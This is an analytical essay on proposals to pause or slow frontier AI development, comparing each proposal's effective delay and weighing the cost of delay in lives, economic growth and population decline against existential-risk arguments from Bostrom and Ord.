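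At a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for governments to pause the biggest training runs indefinitely (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Narrow systems, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, would be exempt. Companies could still sell inference (running finished models for customers), and could use the time to make those models more reliable and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who spoke on the same panel, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

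Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause, to last until alignment and security are in a much better state. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Neither Hendrycks nor Christiano gives an end date, so their pauses could last one year or 30 years.

All these pauses would leave today's AI in use. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog, a character explains that a pause would slow the training of new systems while people kept using existing ones. Much of the economic gain from current models could therefore still spread during a pause.

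### Ten years or more

The AI Futures Project thinks much more than a year or two is needed. Lifland writes that making the risk "very small", as Amodei hopes to do, would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown probably needs an international agreement. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to reach an agreement. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind.

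The group's preferred outcome is "Plan A", set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, companies make all their AI research public, and superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) arrives in 2040. In the post announcing the scenario, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) put the arrival of superintelligence at 2030 without the deal, so the effective delay is about ten years. Plan A is a slowdown, not a pause, because dozens of companies keep improving their systems gradually and in public view.

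The group's later forecasts put that timetable in doubt. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably be able to take over AI research entirely in 2027. If so, a deal in 2029 would come too late to prevent this, and holding superintelligence back until 2040 might delay it by more than ten years.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a fixed term of twenty years without superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set no fixed term in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the researchers think could take decades. It would ban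 training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed limit.

Limiting the size of training runs would not be enough, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so the agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo some beneficial capabilities and that the United States would give up its lead.

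Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They want a treaty without an end date. If they are right about current methods, any fixed term would be arbitrary, because safety would depend on a scientific advance that nobody can schedule.

### From the length of a measure to the effective delay

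The AI Futures Project has estimated how far some of the shorter measures would move AI's arrival, using two milestones. The first is the full automation of AI research, when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The second is the automation of nearly all white-collar work, which requires AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task.

Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

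Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide an extra year or two.

A wait can delay later milestones by more than its own length, while a postponement three times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly delays anything. The effect depends on whether the measure affects the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

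A simplified calculation shows how a wait affects this feedback. Let x be AI's ability to do research, and suppose that it improves at a rate proportional to the ability of the best model already in use. If a new model has to wait L months before researchers can use it, then

rate of improvement at time t = g × x(t − L)

where g is a constant. Set g so that without a wait, ability doubles every four months. When the rule takes effect, companies keep the models they are already using, so for the first L months ability improves at its starting rate instead of accelerating. The table gives the number of months from that point until AI reaches each level.

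| AI's research ability | No wait | Two-month wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 times today's | 8.0 | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| 8 times today's | 12.0 | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| 16 times today's | 16.0 | 20.6 | 31.3 |

A two-month wait delays the first doubling by one month. After that, each doubling takes about 5.2 months instead of 4, so the delay grows to 3.4 months by the time ability has risen eightfold. A nine-month wait delays the eightfold rise by about 11 months, close to the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect because it leaves out human researchers and new computer chips, which would keep contributing during a wait.

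Postponing a pretraining run leaves nearly all of this feedback in place, since researchers can keep using their best models to prepare a better run. A pause that also stopped research would delay AI's arrival longer, so Irving's choice between stopping only the large training runs and also stopping capabilities research matters a lot.

Competitors also limit how much time a pause could gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures are for when others would reach today's frontier, not when they would build superintelligence.

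### How uncertain the estimates are

Lifland's figures are medians, and the delay varies widely between runs of the model. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait also assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls both assumptions generous. Amodei's proposal, however, covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by introducing a series of upgrades that are each too small to trigger it.

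A late start would matter a great deal if AI research is about to become fully automatic. The group's methods date this to between February 2027 and mid-2028. A law that took effect in autumn 2027 could slow the later stages of progress, but on the earliest forecasts it would come too late to affect that first milestone.

The model has also been wrong recently. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, the group inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's overall pace was about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

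Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the model originally extrapolated the length of the coding tasks AI could complete. But nobody knew what length would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

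The size of a delay may still be easier to estimate than the date of a milestone. Lifland compares the arrival of AI with and without a rule, so an error that moves both dates by six months mostly cancels out. But an error about how much AI contributes to research would change the estimated delay, because a waiting period works by restricting that contribution. If AI does less of the work than the group believes, automation will come later and the wait will delay it by less. Gould and Bostock's results add little independent evidence about AI's contribution, since they come from the same model.

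### The proposals side by side

The table below compares each proposal with a generation of about thirty years. Delays of up to two years count as short. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year loses about 2 percent of its people in two years, but 10 percent in ten and 18 percent in twenty. If a proposal has no end date, the length of the delay depends on how soon its condition is met. A dash means none of the works discussed here estimates the effective delay.

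| Proposal | Stated length | Estimated effective delay | Short beside the demographic trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | About 2 weeks to automated AI research and 4 weeks to automated white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Yes |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) | Yes |
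| Amodei's legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days for each model, extendable | About 2 months to automated AI research and 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence from a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Yes |
| Open letter of 2023 | At least 6 months | – | Yes, at its minimum length |
| AI Futures Project's rule on older models | About 9 months for each model | – | Yes |
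| Amodei's goal for pacing | None | 1 to 2 years hoped for | Yes |
| Pause by the United States alone | None | About 6 months until China catches up (Scher and colleagues) | Yes |
| Irving's conditional pause | Until rivals fail to follow | – | Probably, if rivals do not follow |
| Pachocki's perplexity limit | Until a monitoring milestone | – | Depends on the milestone |
| Christiano's pause | Until alignment and security are much better | – | Depends on research |
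| Hendrycks's training pause | Indefinite | – | Not necessarily |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | 2029 to 2040 | About 10 years in the scenario (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | No, a third of a generation |
| ControlAI's proposal | 20 years | – | No, two-thirds of a generation |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement | Until superintelligence is safe to build | Potentially decades, if it holds (Scher and colleagues) | No |
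| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | No end date | – | No |

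## How much would a delay of one, five or thirty years cost?

A delay in AI can cost a society something in three ways. People go without the benefits that AI would have brought during the wait. The society may have fewer researchers and workers by the time AI arrives, and so fewer ideas to start from. And AI may never arrive, in which case people also lose everything it would have brought later. As a sum:

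cost of a delay = benefits missed during the wait + loss from a weaker start + (chance that AI never arrives × value of its later benefits)

The benefits missed during the wait depend mostly on what the technology can do and how many people are ill or poor today, so a slow fall in population hardly changes them. Population decline has more effect on society's starting position when AI arrives, which weakens as the delay gets longer. It also makes never getting AI a greater loss, because a shrinking society is less likely to make the same progress without it.

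The worked example below calculates these costs for delays of 1, 5 and 30 years, as an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes a powerful AI system could arrive on a certain date and compares that with the same system arriving later. One year is the lower end of what Amodei hopes to gain from pacing, and thirty years is about a generation. The example counts only costs and leaves out any safety a delay might add.

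### Deaths during the wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) sets the daily figure against the risks of building superintelligence. In *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) give a UN figure of 63 million deaths for 2025.

Nobody knows what share of these deaths AI could prevent, so the table uses three possible shares and multiplies each by 62 million and by the length of the delay. "Prevent" here means giving someone some more years of life.

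| Share of deaths AI could prevent | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 3.1 million | 19 million |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 31 million | 186 million |
| 50% | 31 million | 155 million | 930 million |

Even the smallest of these figures is about 620,000 preventable deaths, from a one-year delay to an AI that could prevent 1 percent of deaths. The figures are very uncertain because they depend as much on the share of deaths AI could prevent as on the length of the delay. A five-year delay to an AI that prevents 1 percent of deaths would lead to half as many preventable deaths as a one-year delay to one that prevents 10 percent.

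Bostrom thinks that even very advanced AI is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then need more time to spread around the world. If this lag is fixed, it changes when the deaths caused by a delay happen, but not how many there are. For example, if treatments reach patients ten years after the AI arrives, a one-year delay moves them from year ten to year eleven. At a share of 10 percent, 6.2 million people still die who would otherwise have lived.

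The lag leads to far more deaths than a short delay. Over ten years, 620 million people die, including 62 million whom the treatments could have saved. Shortening the lag by a year would save as many people as avoiding a one-year delay, so a government that paused AI could make up for some of the harm by speeding up trials.

A long lag does reduce the number of deaths from a delay if ordinary medicine keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose that each year it eliminates 2 percent of the remaining deaths that AI could have prevented. A one-year delay then leads to about 6.1 million additional deaths with no lag, 5 million with a ten-year lag and 4.1 million with a twenty-year lag. The number also falls if hospitals and regulators can prepare during the delay. If five extra years of preparation cut the lag from ten years to seven and a half, patients get the treatments two and a half years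 late instead of five, and the additional deaths fall from 31 million to about 15.5 million.

Demography affects the number of lives lost to a delay because, as Ritchie and Mathieu note, yearly deaths will keep rising for decades as the world ages. If they rose by 1 percent a year and AI could prevent 10 percent of them, 217 million lives would be lost to a thirty-year delay, compared with 186 million if yearly deaths stayed constant. The effect on a one-year delay would be negligible.

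### Growth during the wait

Estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth vary widely. In September 2026 Anthropic published several scenarios, not predictions, for the American economy in 2030. In one, i-SCOOP reports, AI doubles the normal growth rate and makes the economy 8.3 percent larger than it would have been without AI. In the most extreme, growth reaches 15 percent a year and the economy is 32.4 percent larger. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). They point out that becoming "10 times richer in 15 years" would take growth of 16.6 percent a year.

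The worked example uses a boost of 2 percentage points a year, enough to double the usual American growth rate. If AI adds b to the growth rate and arrives D years late, then on arrival

income shortfall = 1 − e^(−b × D)

If AI raises annual growth by 2 points, from 2 to 4 percent, a one-year delay leaves income 2 percent lower than it would have been without the delay. A five-year delay leaves it 9.5 percent lower, and a thirty-year delay 45 percent lower. The economy falls behind by less than the length of the delay because it still grows at 2 percent while it waits. After a one-year delay, the gap equals half a year's growth at the new rate, and the economy stays half a year behind for as long as the faster growth lasts.

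Comparing lost income with lost lives requires putting a dollar value on a life. American regulators generally use $10 million, a figure Jones also uses to work out what society should spend on making AI safe (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). American income per person is about $86,000, so a life is worth roughly 116 years of income. If the same ratio holds everywhere, preventing 10 percent of the world's deaths each year is worth about 9 percent of the world's annual income.

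A one-year delay therefore costs about 9 percent of a year's income in lives and only about 1 percent in missing growth, which has had little time to build up. A five-year delay costs 44 percent of a year's income in lives and 26 percent in missing growth. Over thirty years, the missing growth costs more than the lives, at 11 years' income compared with 2.6.

These totals include only losses before the AI arrives. If incomes stay 2 percent lower after a one-year delay, within five years of the AI's arrival that loss exceeds the value of the lives lost during the delay. The value placed on a life is also disputable, since many of those who die are old and have fewer years to gain than the average person. But even at a third of that value, the deaths would be the larger cost during a one-year delay.

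### The loss from a weaker start

Population decline adds to these losses because a shrinking population produces fewer ideas during the delay. If the population starts falling by 1 percent a year when the AI would have arrived, it will be 26 percent smaller after thirty years.

Most of these people would be missing even without a delay, but machines would then be doing some of their work. Some of the loss ends when AI arrives, for example when a machine takes over a job nobody was available to do. But discoveries build on one another, so the world also starts the AI era with fewer ideas. Jones's formula gives the size of this shortfall.

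The table compares it with the shortfall from missing growth. The smallest growth boost, 0.06 points a year, is economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of what AI will add to productivity. The largest, 13 points, roughly matches Anthropic's extreme scenario. The thirty-year figure for the largest boost is only arithmetic, since an economy is very unlikely to keep up such growth for so long.

| Cause of the income shortfall | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 30-year delay |
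|---|---|---|---|
| Missing growth boost of 0.06 points | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Missing growth boost of 2 points | 2.0% | 9.5% | 45% |
| Missing growth boost of 13 points | 12% | 48% | 98% |
| Population shrinking 1% a year | 0.005% | 0.11% | 2.2% |
| Population shrinking 2.5% a year, with ideas no harder to find | 0.01% | 0.3% | 8.5% |

With a growth boost of 2 points, the missing growth from a one-year delay is about 400 times as large as the loss from population decline. The ratio falls to about 90 for a five-year delay and 20 for a thirty-year delay, because the loss from population decline grows roughly with the square of time at first, while the missing growth builds up more steadily.

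The figures for a 1 percent decline use the same parameters as before (λ = 1 and β = 3). Jones also uses a second set, in which researchers partly duplicate one another's work (λ = 3/4) and new ideas become harder to find at a slower rate (β = 2). These parameters reduce the thirty-year loss only slightly, from 2.2 percent to 2.0 percent.

The comparison with a constant population leaves out the slowdown that begins when the research workforce stops growing. If we include it, ideas fall short of steady 1 percent annual growth by 0.02 percent after one year, 0.45 percent after five and 10 percent after thirty. This makes a thirty-year delay look much worse, but a one-year delay still causes almost no loss through this channel.

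### If AI never arrives

If the delay becomes permanent, the loss depends on how many years of benefits are counted. Suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for a century. A permanent delay would then lose a hundred times as much as a one-year delay, so a chance of about 1 percent that a one-year delay becomes permanent adds as much expected loss as the one-year delay itself.

For longer delays, that chance has to be higher to matter as much, because the wait itself loses more. The required chance is 5.3 percent for a five-year delay and 43 percent for a thirty-year delay. Over a thousand years, it is 0.1, 0.5 and 3.1 percent for delays of one, five and thirty years. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore worry more about whether a short delay will end than about how long it is meant to last.

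A society loses more from never getting AI if its population is shrinking. With a constant population and β = 3, human researchers working without AI would double the stock of ideas in about 233 years, so a permanent ban on AI would delay progress by centuries, but people could still achieve it eventually. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, income cannot rise above the Empty Planet ceiling, which Jones puts at 60 to 90 percent above today's income, or 170 percent if ideas are not getting harder to find.

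Population decline may also make it more likely that AI never arrives, but this is harder to say. A smaller population would have fewer engineers and fewer customers to share the cost of a chip factory. That could matter after thirty years, when most of today's experienced engineers will have retired. After one year, the difference would be about 1 percent, far less than the chip industry's normal fluctuations.

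### What could change the order

In the worked example, missed benefits are by far the largest loss from a short delay, unless there is a real chance that the delay becomes permanent. The loss from population decline is the smallest. Changing some of the assumptions could change this order.

AI might add very little to growth, in which case population decline could reduce income more than the missed growth would. For a one-year delay, this would happen only if AI added less than about 0.005 percentage points a year to growth. The threshold is 0.02 points for a five-year delay and 0.07 for a thirty-year delay. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.06 is just below the thirty-year threshold, so on that estimate population decline would be the larger source of lost income over thirty years. A short delay would still cost little because both losses would be small, and the case for hurrying would be weaker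 than if AI added more to growth.

Faster population decline could also cost more than the growth lost by delaying AI, but only over a long delay. If the world's population shrank by 2.5 percent a year and ideas were not getting harder to find, income would be 8.5 percent lower after thirty years. That would exceed the loss from delaying AI if AI would have added less than about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

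People who expect AI to prevent few deaths could also reach a different ranking. If AI would prevent 1 percent of deaths, the lives lost in a one-year delay would be worth a little under 1 percent of a year's income, about the same as the missing growth during that year.

The most important assumption is probably that none of AI's benefits arrive until the new system does. But existing AI would stay in use during a pause and could supply some of them.

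### What a frontier pause leaves running

Current models might add a good deal to growth. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in a set of conversations would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI speeds tasks up by about 80 percent on average. Applied to the whole American economy, these estimates imply that models of that generation could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade, doubling the rate seen since 2019.

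This estimate is better evidence of what existing AI could do than of what it will do. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimate might overstate the gains because it leaves out the time people spend on a task outside the conversation, such as checking the answer. It also leaves out how fast firms adopt AI. On the other hand, it assumes that models don't improve, and companies have since released stronger ones, which would stay in use during a pause that began now.

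Acemoglu's estimate is about one-thirtieth as large. *AI Economics* (2026) finds that the two estimates use similar figures for how much of the economy AI can reach, about 18 to 20 percent of all wages, but different figures for how much faster it makes the work. In laboratory experiments, people using AI work 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while Anthropic's usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. People may give Claude the tasks it does best, which would make the usage data overstate the speedup. But experiments on older models may understate what newer ones can do.

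If current models can supply one of the two percentage points of annual growth in the worked example, a pause loses only the other. The income shortfall then falls from 2 percent to 1 percent for a one-year delay, from 9.5 to 4.9 percent for five years, and from 45 to 26 percent for thirty. These figures may still understate the loss, because the gains from existing models would run out once everybody was using them well. That is unlikely within a year but very likely within thirty.

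Adoption has been quick, measured by revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Some of this growth came from better models, so revenue would probably grow more slowly during a pause. Revenue also measures what customers buy, not how well they use it. In the Anthropic scenario where AI doubles American growth, adoption lags behind what AI can do, and people still perform most knowledge work in 2030. Anthropic's economists told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how fast AI is improving and how fast it is spreading through the economy.

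A backlog of unused AI makes a pause less harmful only if working through the backlog is what limits progress. Suppose, for example, that hospitals can test a hundred drugs at a time and already have three hundred promising candidates. A year without new candidates then delays no approvals, because the hospitals still have plenty to test, though they may miss better drugs that a newer AI would have found. If the hospitals have spare capacity instead, every drug found a year later reaches patients a year later. Trials already under way continue in both cases.

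The same distinction applies to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may make each researcher at Anthropic about ten times as productive. Staff there informally report a similar figure, about 12 times, with the company's internal models. But Cotra assumes that progress depends on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two are equally important, researchers who work ten times as fast make discoveries only about three times as fast (the square root of ten).

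Medicine would gain less from the same help, because its experiments often take years. If researchers' work counted for a fifth of progress and experiments for the rest, a tenfold increase in the work would speed up discovery by only about 1.6 times. The slower the experiments are, the less a better AI can shorten them, and the less we lose by pausing. A future AI might predict results well enough to replace some trials, in which case we would lose more by waiting for it.

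### When each year contains more progress

The best argument against assuming that little would be lost in a short pause is that AI is now improving faster. A year of delay in 2026 may hold back much more progress than a year in 2024 would have.

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

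That estimate draws partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company therefore made roughly as much progress in twelve months as it would have made in two years at the earlier pace. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

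The public cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Different ways of analysing the data also give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work, such as curing a disease or running a care home.

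Taken at face value, METR's central estimate means that a one-year pause at Anthropic would hold back two years of progress at the old pace, and a five-year pause would hold back ten. Faster progress could also cause further acceleration, as Cotra warns. If the pace doubled every year, starting at twice the old rate, five years would contain 62 years of progress at the old pace.

But a one-year pause still delays AI's benefits by one calendar year, and a five-year pause by five. Suppose the share of deaths that AI prevents rises steadily from zero to 10 percent and then stays there. A one-year delay eventually leads to 6.2 million additional deaths whether the rise takes five years or twenty. If it takes five years, 5.6 million of those deaths happen within the first five years, compared with 1.4 million if it takes twenty. Faster AI progress therefore means a short delay causes more deaths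 in the near future, even if AI's eventual benefits are no larger. If faster progress also leads to AI that can prevent more deaths, the total rises too.

The same speed brings dangerous capabilities closer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz expects such rapid progress to go badly, and considers stopping the companies as one way to avoid it. When progress is faster, a year of waiting gives up more of AI's benefits but may also do more for safety.

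### Countries that are already shrinking

The worked example assumes that population decline starts gradually, which is too optimistic for countries with too few workers. Employers in Japan need help now, as do those in Russia, where the population began to fall in 1996, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *An Aging World*. Whether a delay of a few years would deprive them of that help depends on whether existing machines could provide most of it.

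Ageing countries have used existing machines before. In *Demographics and Automation* (2021), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how many industrial robots countries adopted between 1993 and 2014. They argue that factories rely on younger and middle-aged workers for manual jobs, so when there are fewer of them, wages rise and firms have more reason to automate.

Countries that aged faster typically adopted more robots. When the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55 rose by 10 percentage points more in one country than in another, that country typically added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers. This is more than half the average increase over the period, which was 3 robots per thousand workers. Ageing alone explains about 35 percent of the difference in robot adoption between countries. In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1 and Japan 13.8,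 compared with 8.4 in the United States.

Robots might instead cause ageing, for example if automated countries attract fewer young immigrants. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo used past birth rates to predict ageing, and found a very similar pattern. Current and future ageing predicted robot adoption but past ageing did not, which suggests that firms were preparing for labour shortages. Countries that aged faster also patented and exported more automation technology, which helped other countries automate too.

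All this happened before today's AI models existed. Worker shortages encourage firms to invent and buy machines even without frontier AI, and a pause would not remove that incentive. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that in the industries easiest to automate, ageing was associated with higher productivity. In an earlier paper, they found that countries with older populations did not grow more slowly.

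However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found this effect for industrial machines but not for computers, and they do not attribute it to automation in services. A robot designed in the 1990s can replace a welder in a factory but not a carer in a nursing home. Ageing countries have fewer people to provide care even as it becomes their fastest-growing need, and the tools that worked best in the past may help least with it.

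If a country's workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, a three-year delay leaves it with about 3 percent fewer workers. Without other improvements, existing AI would have to raise output per worker by about 3 percent to keep total output constant. At Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 percent a year, it would raise output per worker by 5.5 percent in three years, more than enough. At 0.7 percent a year, the low end of the range that *AI Economics* gives for Anthropic's estimates, it would add 2.1 percent, about two-thirds of what is needed. At Acemoglu's 0.06 percent a year, it would add only 0.2 percent. These estimates are for the United States, and an older country might use AI more or less effectively.

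A few years' delay would probably do little extra harm in jobs that existing tools can do, provided firms adopt the tools fairly quickly. In jobs that need a new technology, the country loses the work the technology would have done during the delay. If a future robot could do the work of 100,000 carers, a three-year delay would mean losing 300,000 carer-years of work. That is a serious loss for people who go without care, and it would be just as large if the birth rate had recovered the year before.

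During a thirty-year delay, a workforce that shrinks by 2.5 percent a year would lose more than half its members. South Korea and China could eventually face roughly that rate of decline at today's birth rates. Each remaining worker would have to produce more than twice as much just to keep total output constant. Even if existing AI raised output per worker by 1.8 percent a year for a decade, the total gain would be only about 20 percent. Ordinary innovation, immigration or longer working lives would have to make up the rest.

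## Are the benefits postponed or lost?

A delayed cure still helps later patients, but not those who died waiting for it. Whether a delay postpones benefits or loses them therefore depends on whose benefits count. On the person-affecting view, we should judge a choice by its effects on people who will exist whatever we choose, mainly those alive now. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, whoever they turn out to be.

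On both views, deaths during a delay count as losses. If AI could prevent 10 percent of deaths, a one-year delay would result in 6.2 million deaths that it could have prevented. Many survivors would also lose something. A 60-year-old, for example, might get 24 years of better medicine instead of 25. On the impersonal view, these losses are compared with everything that comes later. If AI would prevent 6.2 million deaths a year for a thousand years, a one-year delay would lose a thousandth of the total benefit.

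The person-affecting view excludes most of that later total. A pause would change people's jobs, where they live and when they conceive their children, so after a few generations different people would be alive. Those people could not complain that an earlier AI would have made them better off, because without the pause they would not have existed. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no weight to living standards in 2200. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence takes this view and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

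### Astronomical waste

Bostrom examined the impersonal view in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003). The paper's moral premise is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so a good life adds the same value whenever someone lives it. Its factual premises are that an advanced civilization could settle other star systems and would have billions of years to use them.

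Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If 10^10 people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. On these assumptions, each second of delay in settling it loses roughly 10^14 potential lives.

This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. A delay loses a short stretch of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose civilization would otherwise last another T years, and a delay of D years raises its chance of surviving from p to p + r. The delay is worthwhile if

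(p + r) × (T − D) > p × T

which is the same as

D < T × r ÷ (p + r)

If T is a billion years and r is one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is at least 10 million years. Bostrom therefore concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

A one-year pause could be worthwhile even without such a vast future. If civilization would last only another thousand years, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be enough to justify the pause.

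The same arithmetic can count against a pause. A pause that raised the chance that humanity never develops advanced technology by one percentage point would be about as bad as an AI that raised the chance of extinction by one point. A pause also prolongs exposure to any hazard, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, that AI would have removed. If that hazard has a 0.01 percent chance of ending civilization each year, and civilization could last a million years, an extra year of exposure loses an average of 100 years of the future, compared with the one year lost by waiting. A one-year pause would then have to reduce AI's own risks by more than 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile.

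Bostrom also noted that speed matters more on a person-affecting view. On that view, it is no loss if potential people never exist, but people alive today may die before the new technology arrives.

### Does a delay also move the end?

The calculation above assumes that civilization will end on a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord questions this assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). He imagines every kind of progress, including science, wealth and moral norms, arriving a year earlier, and asks whether humanity's end would also come a year earlier.

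In the book chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord models history as a curve showing how much value humanity achieves each year, so the area under the curve is the total value. Faster progress moves the curve to the left, and a delay moves it to the right.

Suppose civilization has five centuries left, worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units of value. A century's delay adds another century at today's level before progress resumes.

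| | 1st century | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | 150 |
| Delay, and the end moves too | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 160 |
| Delay, with a fixed end | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | – | 110 |
| Delay, with a fixed end, but progress catches up by the 3rd century | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | 140 |

If a century's delay also postpones humanity's end by a century, no benefits are lost, and humanity gains an extra century at today's level. Ord compares faster progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

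If the end is fixed, humanity loses its final and best century, worth 50, and gets another century worth 10 in exchange. The net loss is 40. The general formula for a delay of D years is

loss = (final yearly value − present yearly value) × D

A one-year delay in this example therefore loses 0.4 units if the end is fixed and gains 0.1 if the end moves. The loss does not depend on how long civilization lasts, except that a longer future may reach a higher final level. The value of preventing extinction grows with the length of the future, so Ord, like Bostrom, thinks it is hard for faster progress to compete with greater safety. For a species with a million years left, gaining a year of progress is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future.

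A loss can also be temporary. In the table's last row, the delayed world catches up by the third century and loses only 10 units. An AI pause could have a similar result if, for example, factories and laboratories prepared for the new systems during the pause.

Ord gives the death of the sun, an asteroid impact and a supervolcano eruption as examples of what could fix the end date. The end might instead depend on what humanity does, such as whether people fight a nuclear war, use up their resources or invent a technology that destroys them. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. But if the final level is five times today's, as in the table, a delay loses value on average whenever the chance of a fixed end is above 20 percent. If the final level is ten times today's, the threshold is 10 percent.

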